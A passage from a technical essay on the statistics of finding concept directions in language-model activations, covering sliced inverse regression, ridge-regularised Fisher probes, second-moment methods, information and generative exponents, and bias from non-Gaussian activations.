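Li tested the method on two simulated models with ten Gaussian inputs, two index directions and 400 examples. With moderate noise, the projection on the first estimated direction had an average squared correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the true index space. The average for the second direction was 0.75 to 0.89, and it fell to about 0.5 when the noise doubled. Using 5, 10 or 20 slices made little difference. The method did better on the model with the weaker signal, because its accuracy depends on how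 far the slice means spread in each direction, not on the overall signal-to-noise ratio.

The eigenvalues can also be used to test how many directions there are. If r directions account for all the differences between the slice means and the inputs are Gaussian, n times the sum of the remaining d − r eigenvalues approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (d − r)(k − r − 1) degrees of freedom. A value too large for this distribution is evidence of another direction. With two slices and r = 1, the distribution has zero degrees of freedom, so yes/no labels cannot be used to test whether one direction is enough. The approximation also assumes that n is much larger than d, which is rarely true of activation datasets.

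### Whitening with fewer examples than dimensions

Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on 700 to 1,400 examples in 4,096 dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker had about 1,000 examples in several thousand dimensions. The sample version of Σ_W has rank at most n − 2, which is less than the number of dimensions in these datasets, so it has no inverse.

Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, explains why Fisher's criterion then stops working. The training examples have no within-class variance along infinitely many directions, and Fisher's ratio is infinite for any of these that separates the class means. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this complete data piling, where all the training examples in a class project to the same point. It generally happens with random labels too, so perfect separation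 of the training examples is not evidence of a concept direction.

A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions where the sample varies and ignores the rest. The choice between total and within-class covariance makes no difference in the population, but it matters here because the two pseudoinverses give vectors at right angles to each other. The pseudoinverse of Σ_W gives a vector that combines only directions in which examples vary within their class. The pseudoinverse of Σ gives what Jung calls the maximal data piling direction, which, among directions with no within-class variance, puts the two classes as far apart as possible.

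Adding a ridge penalty avoids this conflict. Sadeghi and Becker study the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ

for λ greater than zero. Replacing Σ_W with Σ changes the matrix only by p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, so the earlier proof still applies, and both versions give the same direction at any sample size.

The formula divides the component of Δ along each eigenvector of Σ_W by the sum of λ and the variance along that eigenvector. Where the variance is much larger than λ, this is almost the full Fisher correction. Where the variance is much smaller than λ, the formula divides every component by roughly λ, so these components keep the relative sizes they had in Δ.

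As λ grows, w_λ approaches the difference of means. As λ shrinks to zero, w_λ approaches the Fisher discriminant if Σ_W is invertible and the maximal data piling direction otherwise. With few examples, w_λ with a tiny penalty is therefore a poor approximation to the population Fisher discriminant.

The penalty λ also has to suit the scale of the activations. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in the Llama model that Sadeghi and Becker used and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. Setting λ = 1 would give almost the difference of means in Llama and almost no regularisation in Gemma, so they express λ as a multiple of this average. They also found that the best λ for probing was not the best for steering, which worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

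Another option is to keep only the directions with the most variance and whiten within those, as Kazei did with 16 directions. This makes the covariance easy to invert, but it could discard a concept direction with 0.5% of the variance. A ridge penalty keeps every direction that the sample contains.

Σ and Σ_W give the same direction, so a Fisher probe can also use a covariance estimated from unlabelled activations, provided the labelled and unlabelled prompts come from the same distribution.

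### Errors that better whitening cannot fix

Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, prove that, under certain technical conditions, sliced inverse regression converges to the right subspace if and only if d/n approaches zero. For a single-index model with independent standard Gaussian inputs, they also prove that if d/n approaches a positive value, the expected angle between the estimate and β does not shrink to zero as n grows. The covariance in this model is the identity, so whitening is unnecessary and the error comes from noise in the slice means. In a simulation with 200 examples and ten slices, the average angle rose steadily as d/n went from 0.01 to 4.

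According to the formula in the previous section, 1,116 examples in 4,096 dimensions would leave the estimate about 67 degrees from β in whitened coordinates, assuming a balanced step, Gaussian activations and a known Σ. Poulis and colleagues trained their probe on 1,116 examples for single facts, yet it separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

One likely reason is that their regularised probe did not fully whiten the activations. The noise in a difference of means depends on the total variance of the activations, not directly on the number of dimensions. If nearly all of the 17% of variance along the truth direction for single facts comes from the gap between the classes, 1,116 examples are enough to estimate the difference of means to within about 4 degrees of its population direction, which is Σβ rather than β. A small sample can therefore give a precise estimate of Σβ but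 only a noisy estimate of β, and the ridge family interpolates between the two.

Lin and colleagues handle high dimensions by assuming that only a few coordinates matter. Their method keeps the coordinates whose averages differ most between slices, then runs sliced inverse regression on those. This approach suits data such as gene measurements better than the residual stream.

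## Links that defeat first-order estimators, and what second moments recover

Least squares and sliced inverse regression fail on symmetric links because the average activation doesn't shift with the label. But the spread of the activations along the index direction does change with the label, and second-moment estimators use this.

### Principal Hessian directions

Let z be a whitened Gaussian activation and f(z) the expected label. For the j-th coordinate of z, Stein's lemma is E[zⱼu(z)] = E[∂u/∂zⱼ]. Choosing u(z) = zᵢf(z) and applying the product rule gives

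E[zᵢzⱼf] = δᵢⱼE[f] + E[zᵢ ∂f/∂zⱼ]

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Applying the lemma again turns the last term into the average of ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ. In matrix form,

E[y(zzᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(z)]

The right side is the average Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With a single index direction η, scaled to length 1 in whitened coordinates, and t = ηᵀz, this becomes

E[y(zzᵀ − I)] = E[g″(t)] ηηᵀ

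If E[g″(t)] is not zero, η is the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. The method of principal Hessian directions, which Bruna and Hsu trace to a 1992 paper by Li, averages y(zzᵀ − I) over the sample and keeps the r eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2) returns them to the original coordinates. For inputs with another known density, a second-order score function replaces zzᵀ − I.

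Least squares fails for the squared link g(t) = t², but this link has g″ = 2 everywhere, so the matrix is 2ηηᵀ and the method recovers η. In the earlier example, the method would find the positive-to-negative direction from labels for how emotional the reply is.

The method also handles interactions, such as a label equal to the product t₁t₂ of two projections, which neither projection predicts alone. The average Hessian then has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and its two eigenvectors span the right plane, although they point along t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂, not the original directions. For the link t₁ + t₂², the second derivative along the first direction is zero, so principal Hessian directions finds only the second direction. Least squares finds only the first, so a researcher needs both methods.

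The first- and second-order estimators both fail for some links. For g(t) = t³ − 3t, the average slope is E[3t² − 3] = 0 and the average curvature is E[6t] = 0, so both estimators return only noise even though the label is a deterministic function of the projection.

### Comparing the spread within slices

Sliced average variance estimation is the inverse-regression counterpart. It whitens the activations and groups them by label, like sliced inverse regression, but then computes the covariance matrix Vⱼ of each slice instead of its mean. With pⱼ as the share of examples in slice j, it takes the leading eigenvectors of

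p₁(I − V₁)² + … + pₖ(I − Vₖ)²

If the activations are Gaussian and b is orthogonal to the index directions, then bᵀz is independent of the index projections and the label. Within every slice, bᵀz therefore has variance 1 and zero covariance with the projection onto any direction orthogonal to b. So (I − Vⱼ)b = 0 for every slice j, and only index directions can contribute to the matrix.

Without the squares, the weighted average of I − Vⱼ would equal the covariance of the slice means, which is zero for symmetric links. Suppose the label is t² and the researcher splits the examples at the median. The variance along η is 0.14 in the low slice and 1.86 in the high slice. These deviations from 1 cancel in the plain average, but their squares average to 0.73, which is the eigenvalue for η.

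For a yes/no label with equal slice means, this method and principal Hessian directions give the same directions, because both matrices depend only on how far the covariance of the "yes" slice differs from I. They can disagree on graded labels. For example, if the label y is t times independent mean-zero noise, its average is zero for every activation, so principal Hessian directions finds nothing. The extreme labels still come mostly from activations with large |t|, which slicing detects. Principal Hessian directions would also work if the labels were squared, because the average of y² for a given activation is proportional to t².

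Slicing by variance needs more examples than dimensions in every slice, because any direction with no sample variance looks like a strong signal.

### A feature stored as distance

A small text classifier, published as an interpretability puzzle, contains a feature of this kind. The classifier detects eight properties of a text, including whether it mentions food and whether it mentions a country. Linear probes on one hidden layer, which has 64 coordinates, detect seven of the properties almost perfectly, but the country probe does no better than chance. Given one text that mentions a country and one that doesn't, it ranks the first higher 49% of the time, while a small nonlinear probe does so 99% of the time.

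The layer stores both properties on nearly the same axis. The sign of the projection indicates food, and its distance from zero indicates a country, since texts that mention a country lie close to zero. The squared projection on the food direction alone ranks the pairs correctly about 98% of the time. The two properties are statistically independent in the data, so this result doesn't come from food and countries appearing together.

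A difference of means can't find such an axis, because both groups have nearly the same average along it. Their variances differ, and second-moment methods use that difference. Bruna and Hsu describe a general version for Gaussian inputs. If the label is 1 inside a symmetric convex region around the average, the variance inside is less than 1 along every relevant direction, and principal Hessian directions recovers all of them. The puzzle's activations aren't Gaussian, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The puzzle does show that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent, though one teaching example can't show how often language models store features this way.

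### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

The cubic link t³ − 3t belongs to a family called the Hermite polynomials:

He₁ = t, He₂ = t² − 1, He₃ = t³ − 3t, He₄ = t⁴ − 6t² + 3, …

The Hermite polynomials Heₖ are orthogonal under the standard normal distribution, so the average product of any two different ones is zero. Any link with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. For smooth links, applying Stein's lemma k times shows that E[y Heₖ(t)] equals the average k-th derivative of g. Least squares therefore uses the first-degree term of the sum, and principal Hessian directions uses the second-degree term.

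The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E[y Heₖ(t)] is nonzero. It is 1 for tanh(t), 2 for t² and 3 for t³ − 3t. An estimator that uses the labels only through averages of y times a function of the activation needs a moment of at least this order.

### Transforming the label

Relabeling the data can change the information exponent. The inequality t³ − 3t > 2 holds exactly when t > 2, so replacing the cubic score with a yes/no label for "score above 2" gives a step at two standard deviations. This lowers the exponent from 3 to 1, and least squares can then estimate the direction. According to the earlier table, doing so takes about 312,000 prompts at d = 4096 for a relative squared error of 0.1.

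That cutoff wastes most of the data. The best transformation replaces each label with the average of t among examples with that label, which reduces the number of prompts needed to about 60,000 if the scores are noiseless. Sliced inverse regression estimates the same averages from the slice means and does not require the link to be known.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien et al., 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. Equivalently, it is the smallest k for which the average of Heₖ(t) varies with the label. The exponent is 1 if the slice means differ, and 2 if the means are all the same but the slice variances along η differ.

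Every polynomial link has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, and it is 2 only if the polynomial is even. The non-polynomial link g(t) = t²exp(−t²) has an exponent of 4. It increases with t² until t² = 1 and then decreases, so each label below the peak comes from two values of t², one on either side of 1. Given the label, the probability of each value is inversely proportional to its distance from 1. The average of t² is therefore exactly 1 in every slice, as it is for an irrelevant direction.

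### Why graded scores are worth collecting

Transforming a yes/no label cannot lower its information exponent, because any function of a label y coded 0 and 1 can be written as a + by, which only shifts and rescales it. The label's information and generative exponents are therefore equal, and their shared value depends on the cutoff used to create the label.

Suppose a model gives a bland refusal when t is within 0.5 standard deviations of its average, an alarmed refusal when t is more than 1.61 standard deviations away, and complies in between. If the judge records only whether the model refused, about 49% of prompts get a 1. The average of t is the same for both labels because the link is even. The variance of t is also the same, because the low variance of the bland refusals offsets the high variance of the alarmed ones, so the exponent is 4. If the judge records the two kinds of refusal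 separately, the variance of t differs across the three groups and the exponent is 2.

Damian and colleagues prove that no processing of the label, random or deterministic, can lower the generative exponent, so merging categories can't lower it either. Researchers can turn graded scores into yes/no labels later, but they can't recover grades that the judge didn't record.

Noise limits this advantage. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) studies even link functions with heavy Gaussian noise in the labels. For t², ten times as much noise variance requires about ten times as many examples. For He₄, where principal Hessian directions works only after a transformation, the algorithms studied need about a hundred times as many, although an exhaustive search would need only ten times as many. In the second case,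 having several independent judges score each answer can require fewer judgements in total than collecting more prompts, because averaging m scores divides the variance of the judging noise by m and the required number of prompts by about m².

### How many examples the exponents imply

With unlimited computing power, a researcher could find the right direction by testing a fine grid of candidates, using a number of examples proportional to d, whatever the exponent. That grid is far too large to search when d is in the thousands. Damian and colleagues show that when the inputs are Gaussian and the generative exponent is k, practical algorithms need on the order of d^(k/2) examples for k above 2. Around d examples are enough when k is 1 or 2.

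The lower bound covers statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions, and low-degree algorithms, which compute polynomials of limited degree in the data. Some algorithms outside these classes do better on special noiseless problems, such as periodic links, by exploiting exact algebraic structure. The same paper proves the upper bound by giving an algorithm that reaches d^(k/2).

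The table shows the order of magnitude for d = 4096, ignoring constant factors. The raw-label column applies to methods that use only averages of y times a function of the activation.

| Link or label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples, raw label | Examples, best transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(t) | 1 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| t² | 2 | 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| t³ − 3t | 3 | 1 | 262,000 | 4,096 |
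| t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| t times mean-zero noise | none | 2 | impossible | 4,096 |
| t²exp(−t²) | 4 | 4 | 17 million | 17 million |
| Refusal at the centre or far out, yes/no label | 4 | 4 | 17 million | 17 million |

These limits also apply to neural probes. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a gradient-based training method for two-layer networks and proves that it nearly matches the d^(k/2) bound. In tests on the link t²exp(−t²) with d from 37 to 122, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as d².

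The constants also matter, especially for even links. Least squares improves gradually with more data, whereas an even link has a threshold below which the best known efficient algorithms do no better than guessing. Defilippis and colleagues use a formula from earlier work for this threshold when the exponent is 2:

n/d = 1 / E[(E[t² − 1 | y])²]

The threshold is 0.5 prompts per activation dimension for noiseless t² scores. It rises to 1.36, or about 5,600 prompts at d = 4096, for a yes/no label that equals 1 for the half of prompts with the largest |t|. In the refusal example, the threshold is about 2,800 prompts for the three-category label, while the two-category label requires on the order of 17 million.

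Kazei's dataset has n/d = 0.27, and Poulis and colleagues trained probes with n/d of at most 0.34, both below even the noiseless threshold. If the activations were Gaussian and the link even, these datasets would be too small to find the direction in the full activation space, so they can't rule out features with even links. The threshold holds in the limit of large d and assumes no prior knowledge of the direction, so it doesn't apply to a search restricted to a few dimensions, like Kazei's.

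### Several directions

When there are several index directions, finding some of them can make the others easier to find. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) gives the example y = s₁ + s₁s₂s₃, where each s is the sign of a different projection. Estimating all three directions at once requires a third moment and about d^(3/2) examples. A first-order estimator can instead find the first direction from the s₁ term. Once s₁ is known, the product s₂s₃ can be computed from the label, and second moments can be used to estimate the other two directions. Both steps need only about d examples.

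Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, turn this into a general theory for Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of directions. At each step, their algorithm finds the directions with the lowest generative exponent and adds the projections on them to the label. The generative leap exponent k is the largest exponent across these steps. About d^(k/2) examples suffice, or d if that is larger, and low-degree algorithms can't succeed with substantially fewer. The algorithm doesn't need to know the link, because it compares the labels of pairs of examples in a way that covers many label transformations at once. After the first step, the added projections make a yes/no label non-binary, so transforming it can help find the remaining directions.

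The exponent is at most 2 for polynomials, for intersections of half-spaces (regions defined by several linear cutoffs) and for networks built from piecewise-linear units. It is r for the sign of a product of r projections, because any smaller set of those projections carries no information about the label. High exponents are fragile, because if a noiseless label depends on the projections through a fixed function, almost any linear mixing of the projections lowers the exponent to 2 or less. The refusal example above is also fragile, since moving either cutoff slightly would give the two labels different variances.

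This suggests that exponents above 2 should be rare in language models, but the directions may still be hard to find. A small change to a fragile link produces only a weak second-moment signal, and the number of examples needed grows as the signal weakens. The constant factor can also grow exponentially with the number of directions.

### Activations with rotational symmetry

The Hermite polynomials are specific to Gaussian inputs. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with spherical harmonics, a similar family of functions on the sphere. The theory covers a single index direction and any rotationally symmetric input distribution, which includes every elliptical distribution after whitening. For harmonics of degree ℓ ≥ 2, the required number of examples is about d^(ℓ/2) divided by the strength of the signal at that degree,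 so a researcher can choose the degree that needs the fewest examples.

The degree-2 version modifies principal Hessian directions by replacing zzᵀ − I with d·uuᵀ − I, where u is z divided by its length. This corrects a fault that appears when the distribution is elliptical but not Gaussian. If the label is correlated with the length of z, the original matrix contains an extra multiple of I, which shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount. The eigenvalue for η may then no longer be the largest in absolute value.

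Discarding the length increases computing time at higher exponents, even though the length contains no information about the direction. For Gaussian inputs with k above 2, Joshi and colleagues show that the required number of examples stays at d^(k/2), but the computing time rises from about d^(k/2+1) to d^k. At k = 4 and d = 4096, the computing time increases by a factor of about 4,000. At k = 2, the two times are about the same.

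Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz extend the theory to several directions and find that the method needing the fewest examples isn't always the fastest. In one case they study, where the label is a random mixture of two sign products, one method needs about d⁴ examples and d⁸ steps of computation, and another needs d⁵ examples and d⁷ steps. At d = 4096, even d⁴ is about 280 trillion prompts, so the choice between them doesn't matter in practice for language-model activations.

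## What a non-elliptical distribution does to the estimate

The guarantees so far mostly assume that activations are Gaussian, or at least rotationally symmetric after whitening. Least squares and sliced inverse regression can work under a weaker assumption, the linearity condition, which has to hold only for the index directions.

### Why the linearity condition is enough

Let z be a whitened activation, and let η be the index direction in whitened coordinates, scaled to length 1. As in the earlier proof for sliced inverse regression, the linearity condition means that, among activations with the same projection on η, every projection at right angles to η averages to zero. Since the label depends on z only through ηᵀz, any function T(y) of the label satisfies

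E[T(y) z] = η · E[T(y) ηᵀz]

The earlier proof covers the case where T(y) picks out one slice. Setting T(y) = y gives the same guarantee for least squares, for any link function. In *Estimating multi-index models with response-conditional least squares*, Klock, Lanteri and Vigogna (2020) prove that the same condition also suffices for fitting least squares separately within each slice.

Elliptical distributions satisfy the condition for every η. After whitening, such a distribution is rotationally symmetric, so flipping the sign of the component orthogonal to η leaves it unchanged. The mean of that component given ηᵀz therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. Conversely, Leeb (2013) notes in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data* that if every direction satisfies the condition, the whitened distribution must be rotationally symmetric.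 A researcher needs the condition only for the directions that the model's behaviour depends on, but those directions are unknown.

### Second moments also need constant spread

Principal Hessian directions and sliced average variance estimation use the spread of the activations as well as their average. For a unit vector b at right angles to η, the linearity condition gives

bᵀE[T(y)(zzᵀ − I)]b = E[T(y)(Var(bᵀz | ηᵀz) − 1)]

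This is zero for every T if the conditional variance is always 1. If that variance changes with ηᵀz, an irrelevant direction can look like an index direction.

Suppose t = ηᵀz is standard normal and another coordinate equals t·e, where e is an independent standard normal. The average of t·e given t is zero, so the linearity condition holds and first-order methods are safe. But the variance of t·e given t is t². If the label is t², the matrix for principal Hessian directions has an eigenvalue of 2 for both coordinates, so the eigenvalues don't identify which coordinate determines the label. Sliced average variance estimation fails too, because the two coordinates have equal variances in every slice.

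Elliptical distributions cause fewer problems because the conditional variance is the same for every b. This variance can change the order of the eigenvalues, as in the previous section, but it can't affect one irrelevant direction differently from the others. Leeb points out that if every direction satisfies the linearity condition and even one also has constant conditional variance, the distribution is Gaussian.

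### A curved relation between two features

Suppose x₁ measures how harmful a request is and has a standard normal distribution. A second feature, x₂, measures how clear-cut the request is, so it is high for both very harmful and very harmless requests:

x₂ = x₁² − 1 + noise

The noise is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model refuses when x₁ exceeds 1, which happens for 16% of prompts. Given x₁, the second feature has no effect on refusal.

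The two features are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 3, and each has covariance φ(1) ≈ 0.242 with the label. x₂ covaries with the label because clear-cut requests are more common among the refusals. Dividing by the variances gives least-squares slopes of 0.242 and 0.081, so the estimate is 18 degrees from x₁. In whitened coordinates the error is 30 degrees. The Fisher discriminant and two-slice inverse regression have the same error.

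With a threshold of c instead of 1, the covariance of x₂ with the label is cφ(c), and the tangent of the angle is c/3. A threshold of 0 gives no tilt at all, and a threshold of 2 gives 34 degrees. For a smooth link g, the tangent is

E[g″(x₁)] / (3 E[g′(x₁)])

This is the average curvature of the link g divided by three times its average slope. Researchers use least squares here because they don't know g, but the error now depends on g, so they can't correct it without learning something about g. In the zero-threshold case, the average of x₂ given x₁ is still a curve, but its effects on the two sides of the threshold cancel, so the linearity condition is sufficient but not necessary.

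Genzel and Kutyniok (2018), in *The Mismatch Principle*, give a general formula for this bias. In whitened coordinates, it is the length of

E[g(ηᵀz) · (z − η(ηᵀz))]

which is the covariance of the label with the part of the activation at right angles to η. In the example its length is 0.14. Their error bound for least squares adds this bias to a sampling term. More data shrinks the sampling term but not the bias.

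Whether the bias or the sampling error matters more depends on n. Suppose the activation has d = 4096 coordinates, and all those outside the example are independent Gaussian noise. If Σ is known, the sampling error is larger than the 30-degree bias until n reaches about 28,000. With 1,000 labelled prompts, one curved relation of this kind would be a minor problem. But real activations could contain many such relations, and their biases would add up.

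With enough data, an unregularised logistic probe would find x₁ in this example. The labels are noiseless, so x₁ is the only direction that separates them perfectly, and the logistic loss approaches zero only along it. Here, the disagreement between logistic regression and least squares shows that the activations are non-Gaussian. With noisy labels, logistic regression can be biased as well.

### Two clusters of prompts

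Some distributions that are far from elliptical don't distort the estimate. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts form two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, in coordinates where that covariance is the identity. The Fisher direction then runs along the line joining the cluster centres, and the linearity condition holds exactly for it, as we saw earlier. The model may refuse some harmless prompts and answer some harmful ones, as long as refusal depends on the activation only through its projection onto this direction.

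The condition also holds for directions along which the clusters don't differ, but it fails for directions in between. Suppose refusal depends only on x₁, but harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in both x₁ and x₂. The two clusters are equally large, with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) in units of the standard deviation within a cluster, and the model refuses when x₁ is positive. As x₁ increases, the average of x₂ follows an S-shaped curve from one cluster's value to the other's. Least squares then gives a direction tilted 31 degrees from x₁ towards the line joining the centres, which is 45 degrees from x₁. With centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the tilt is only 7 degrees.

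In the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, the more cleanly the two sets separate, the closer the estimate gets to the difference between them, regardless of what determines the model's output.

If the researcher knows which cluster each prompt belongs to, they can correct the estimate by subtracting the cluster's average activation and average label from each example, then running least squares on what remains. Stein's lemma holds within each Gaussian cluster, so this recovers x₁. The signal is much weaker, though, because it comes from the prompts near the boundary. In the example with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), only 2.3% of the prompts in each cluster get the less common label. The required sample size is about 312,000 prompts at d = 4096, the same as for a threshold of two standard deviations in the earlier table.

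### Independent sources

Suppose that h is a linear mix of independent sources, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A source could be a concept that varies independently of all the others. If βᵀh depends on only one source, the other sources average to zero at every value of that source, so the linearity condition holds exactly. This is true even if that source is skewed, two-valued or heavy-tailed. The conditional variance is also constant, so second-moment methods are safe. The two features in the 18-degree example aren't a mix of this kind, because x₂ depends on the square of x₁.

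Reading two sources can break the condition. Goldstein and Wei (2016), in *Non-Gaussian Observations in Nonlinear Compressed Sensing via Stein Discrepancies*, use a version of Stein's lemma that explains why. For any variable s with mean 0 and variance 1, there is another variable s* for which

E[s f(s)] = E[f′(s*)]

The two variables have the same distribution only if s is Gaussian. Suppose β weights the sources by w₁, w₂ and so on. Applying the identity to one source at a time shows that the covariance of source i with the label is wᵢ times an average slope of g, which can differ between sources. A source with zero weight still has zero covariance with the label, but the estimate can combine the other sources in the wrong proportions.

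For example, let s₁ and s₂ be strongly right-skewed exponential variables, shifted to have mean zero, and let the behaviour appear when 2s₁ + s₂ exceeds a threshold. The table shows the least-squares estimate with unlimited data.

| Share of prompts that show the behaviour | Fitted weight of s₁ relative to s₂ (true value 2) | Error in whitened coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.64 | 5° towards s₂ |
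| 25% | 1.91 | 1° towards s₂ |
| 10% | 2.56 | 5° towards s₁ |
| 1.3% | 4.18 | 13° towards s₁ |

The error is largest for the rarest behaviour, because extreme values of 2s₁ + s₂ come mostly from extreme values of s₁. If the two weights were equal, the error would be zero by symmetry.

A slightly curved link shows when to expect trouble. Scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, and let g(t) = t + ct². Least squares then gives source i the weight

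wᵢ(1 + c·wᵢ·skewnessᵢ)

If β has weight on a single source, the factor in brackets only rescales the estimate. If its weight is spread roughly evenly over many sources, each wᵢ is small and every factor is close to 1. The distortion is largest when β has weight on a few sources whose weights or skewness differ.

Goldstein and Wei bound the bias when the coordinates are independent and identically distributed. The bias is zero if the link is linear, or if the coordinates are Gaussian and the link meets mild conditions. If the coordinates are Gaussian apart from a small contamination, their bound shrinks to zero with the amount of contamination, so a small departure from normality of this kind causes only a small error.

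### Most directions are nearly safe

There is a general argument that the linearity condition should rarely matter in high dimensions. A projection on a random direction adds up small contributions from thousands of coordinates, and such sums tend to be nearly Gaussian. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that, under suitable conditions, two projections on randomly chosen directions have a joint distribution close to Gaussian.

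As Leeb explains, this result suggests that the linearity condition nearly holds for most directions, but doesn't prove it. Two random directions in high dimensions are almost at right angles, so the result provides little information about pairs that are close to parallel. Hall and Li closed this gap in 1993 by showing that, for most β, the average of every other projection given βᵀh is nearly linear in βᵀh. Leeb added that the conditional variance is nearly constant for most β, which extends the argument to second-moment methods. *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2014) extends both results to several directions at once, provided their number is small compared with log d.

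"Small compared with log d" is a demanding requirement, since log d is only 8.3 at d = 4096. Steinberger and Leeb's explicit bound on the share of directions that their guarantee leaves out stays above 100% until d exceeds roughly 10²⁵, even with the most favourable constants. They don't know whether their bounds are tight, and they expect better ones to be possible under stronger assumptions. The condition may well hold for most directions at d = 4096, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

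The more basic objection is that concept directions aren't random draws, since training shapes both the activations and the later layers that use them. Steinberger and Leeb write that their methods can't deal with a fixed distribution and a fixed set of directions, which is what a researcher has. If a direction separates two kinds of prompt, the activations projected onto it may have two peaks, making it one of the least Gaussian directions in the space.

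The 18-degree example shows that both sides can be right. If we add 4,094 independent Gaussian coordinates to x₁ and x₂, a random direction in whitened coordinates typically has an overlap of about 1/64 with each of the two features, so their curved relation hardly affects it. Checking linearity along random directions would therefore miss the problem, because nearly every direction satisfies the condition except the one that controls refusal.

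The argument is stronger if a behaviour depends on many weak features, because its index direction is then more like a random one. A direction that depends on one independent source is also safe, for a different reason, given above. The risky cases are a few unequal sources, oblique clusters and features that depend on each other nonlinearly.

Leeb recommends a diagnostic by Li that checks a candidate direction without any labels. It searches for the projection whose average, given the candidate's projection, is most nonlinear. In the example, the search would find x₂ when the candidate is x₁. But the candidate comes from an estimator that may be biased, so the true index direction could fail the check even if the candidate passes.

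### What changes when the link is known

In *On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data*, Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023) study single-index models with non-Gaussian inputs, but they assume that the link is known. With the correct link and noiseless labels, the true direction predicts every label perfectly, so it minimizes the squared error whatever the distribution of the inputs. A non-Gaussian distribution can still make that direction harder to find.

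They search for it with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a candidate direction after each new example. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the true one, so most of the steps go toward moving away from the start. They prove that, for rotationally symmetric inputs, moving away takes about as many examples as in the Gaussian case. The start has to be slightly better than a typical random one, but a few restarts are enough to find one.

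Without rotational symmetry, guarantees for the estimate need stronger assumptions. One result covers smooth links with an information exponent of at most 2. It requires every two-dimensional projection of the inputs to be within a constant times 1/√d of a Gaussian, where distance is how far probability mass must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. At d = 4096, 1/√d is about 0.016 standard deviations. Two well-separated clusters of prompts would violate this assumption by a wide margin. Even when it holds, the number of restarts in the guarantee can grow as a power of d.

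They also consider inputs whose coordinates are independent, identically distributed and non-Gaussian. The squared error, as a function of the candidate direction, is then close to the error for Gaussian inputs if the true and candidate directions both spread their weight over many coordinates. If either direction concentrates its weight on a few coordinates, the difference between the two errors does not necessarily shrink as the dimension d grows. They argue that gradient descent still succeeds when the true direction is spread out, but this argument depends on an unproved conjecture that gradient descent rarely passes through concentrated directions.

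In simulations, gradient descent worked well on inputs with independent uniform coordinates when the link had an information exponent of 2. With the cubic link t³ − 3t, it converged quickly on Gaussian inputs but often got stuck on uniform ones.

Bruna and colleagues leave the case of an unknown link open, and much of the later theory assumes Gaussian inputs. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for unknown monotone links that tolerates corrupted labels, but its guarantee is for Gaussian inputs, and it leaves other distributions to future work. Defilippis and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs. They expect their results to hold more widely but have not proved this. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) covers some non-Gaussian inputs for index models, but its proof depends on independent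 coordinates. None of these results covers an unknown link together with the clustered or nonlinearly related features that cause the bias in the examples above.

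## How close real residual-stream activations come to the assumptions

Most measurements of activations describe their distribution but don't show how large an estimate's error would be. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on that error, in a comparison that tests Stein's lemma itself on a trained transformer.

### Stein's lemma in a small transformer

Each layer reads the residual-stream vector h and adds another vector, w, to it. Oskin compared two matrices that describe how w responds to h. The first is the best linear predictor:

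A = Cov(w, h) Σ⁻¹

Each row of A is the least-squares fit for one coordinate of w. The rows of the mean Jacobian, E[∂w/∂h], are the average gradients of those coordinates. If h is Gaussian, the two matrices are equal by Stein's lemma.

The cosine between them was 0.44 (64 degrees) on real activations and 0.98 (11 degrees) on synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance. Both comparisons use the same layers and Σ, so a covariance matrix that is hard to invert can't explain the difference. Heavy tails also make least squares noisier, so part of the gap may be sampling error that more data would remove.

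Oskin also looked at the antisymmetric part of A, which describes how a layer rotates the stream rather than stretching it. Replacing the real activations with Gaussian ones changed the direction of this part by about 65 degrees but reduced its size by less than a fifth. The shape of the distribution therefore affected the direction of the fit more than its size, which is a problem for anyone trying to recover the direction.

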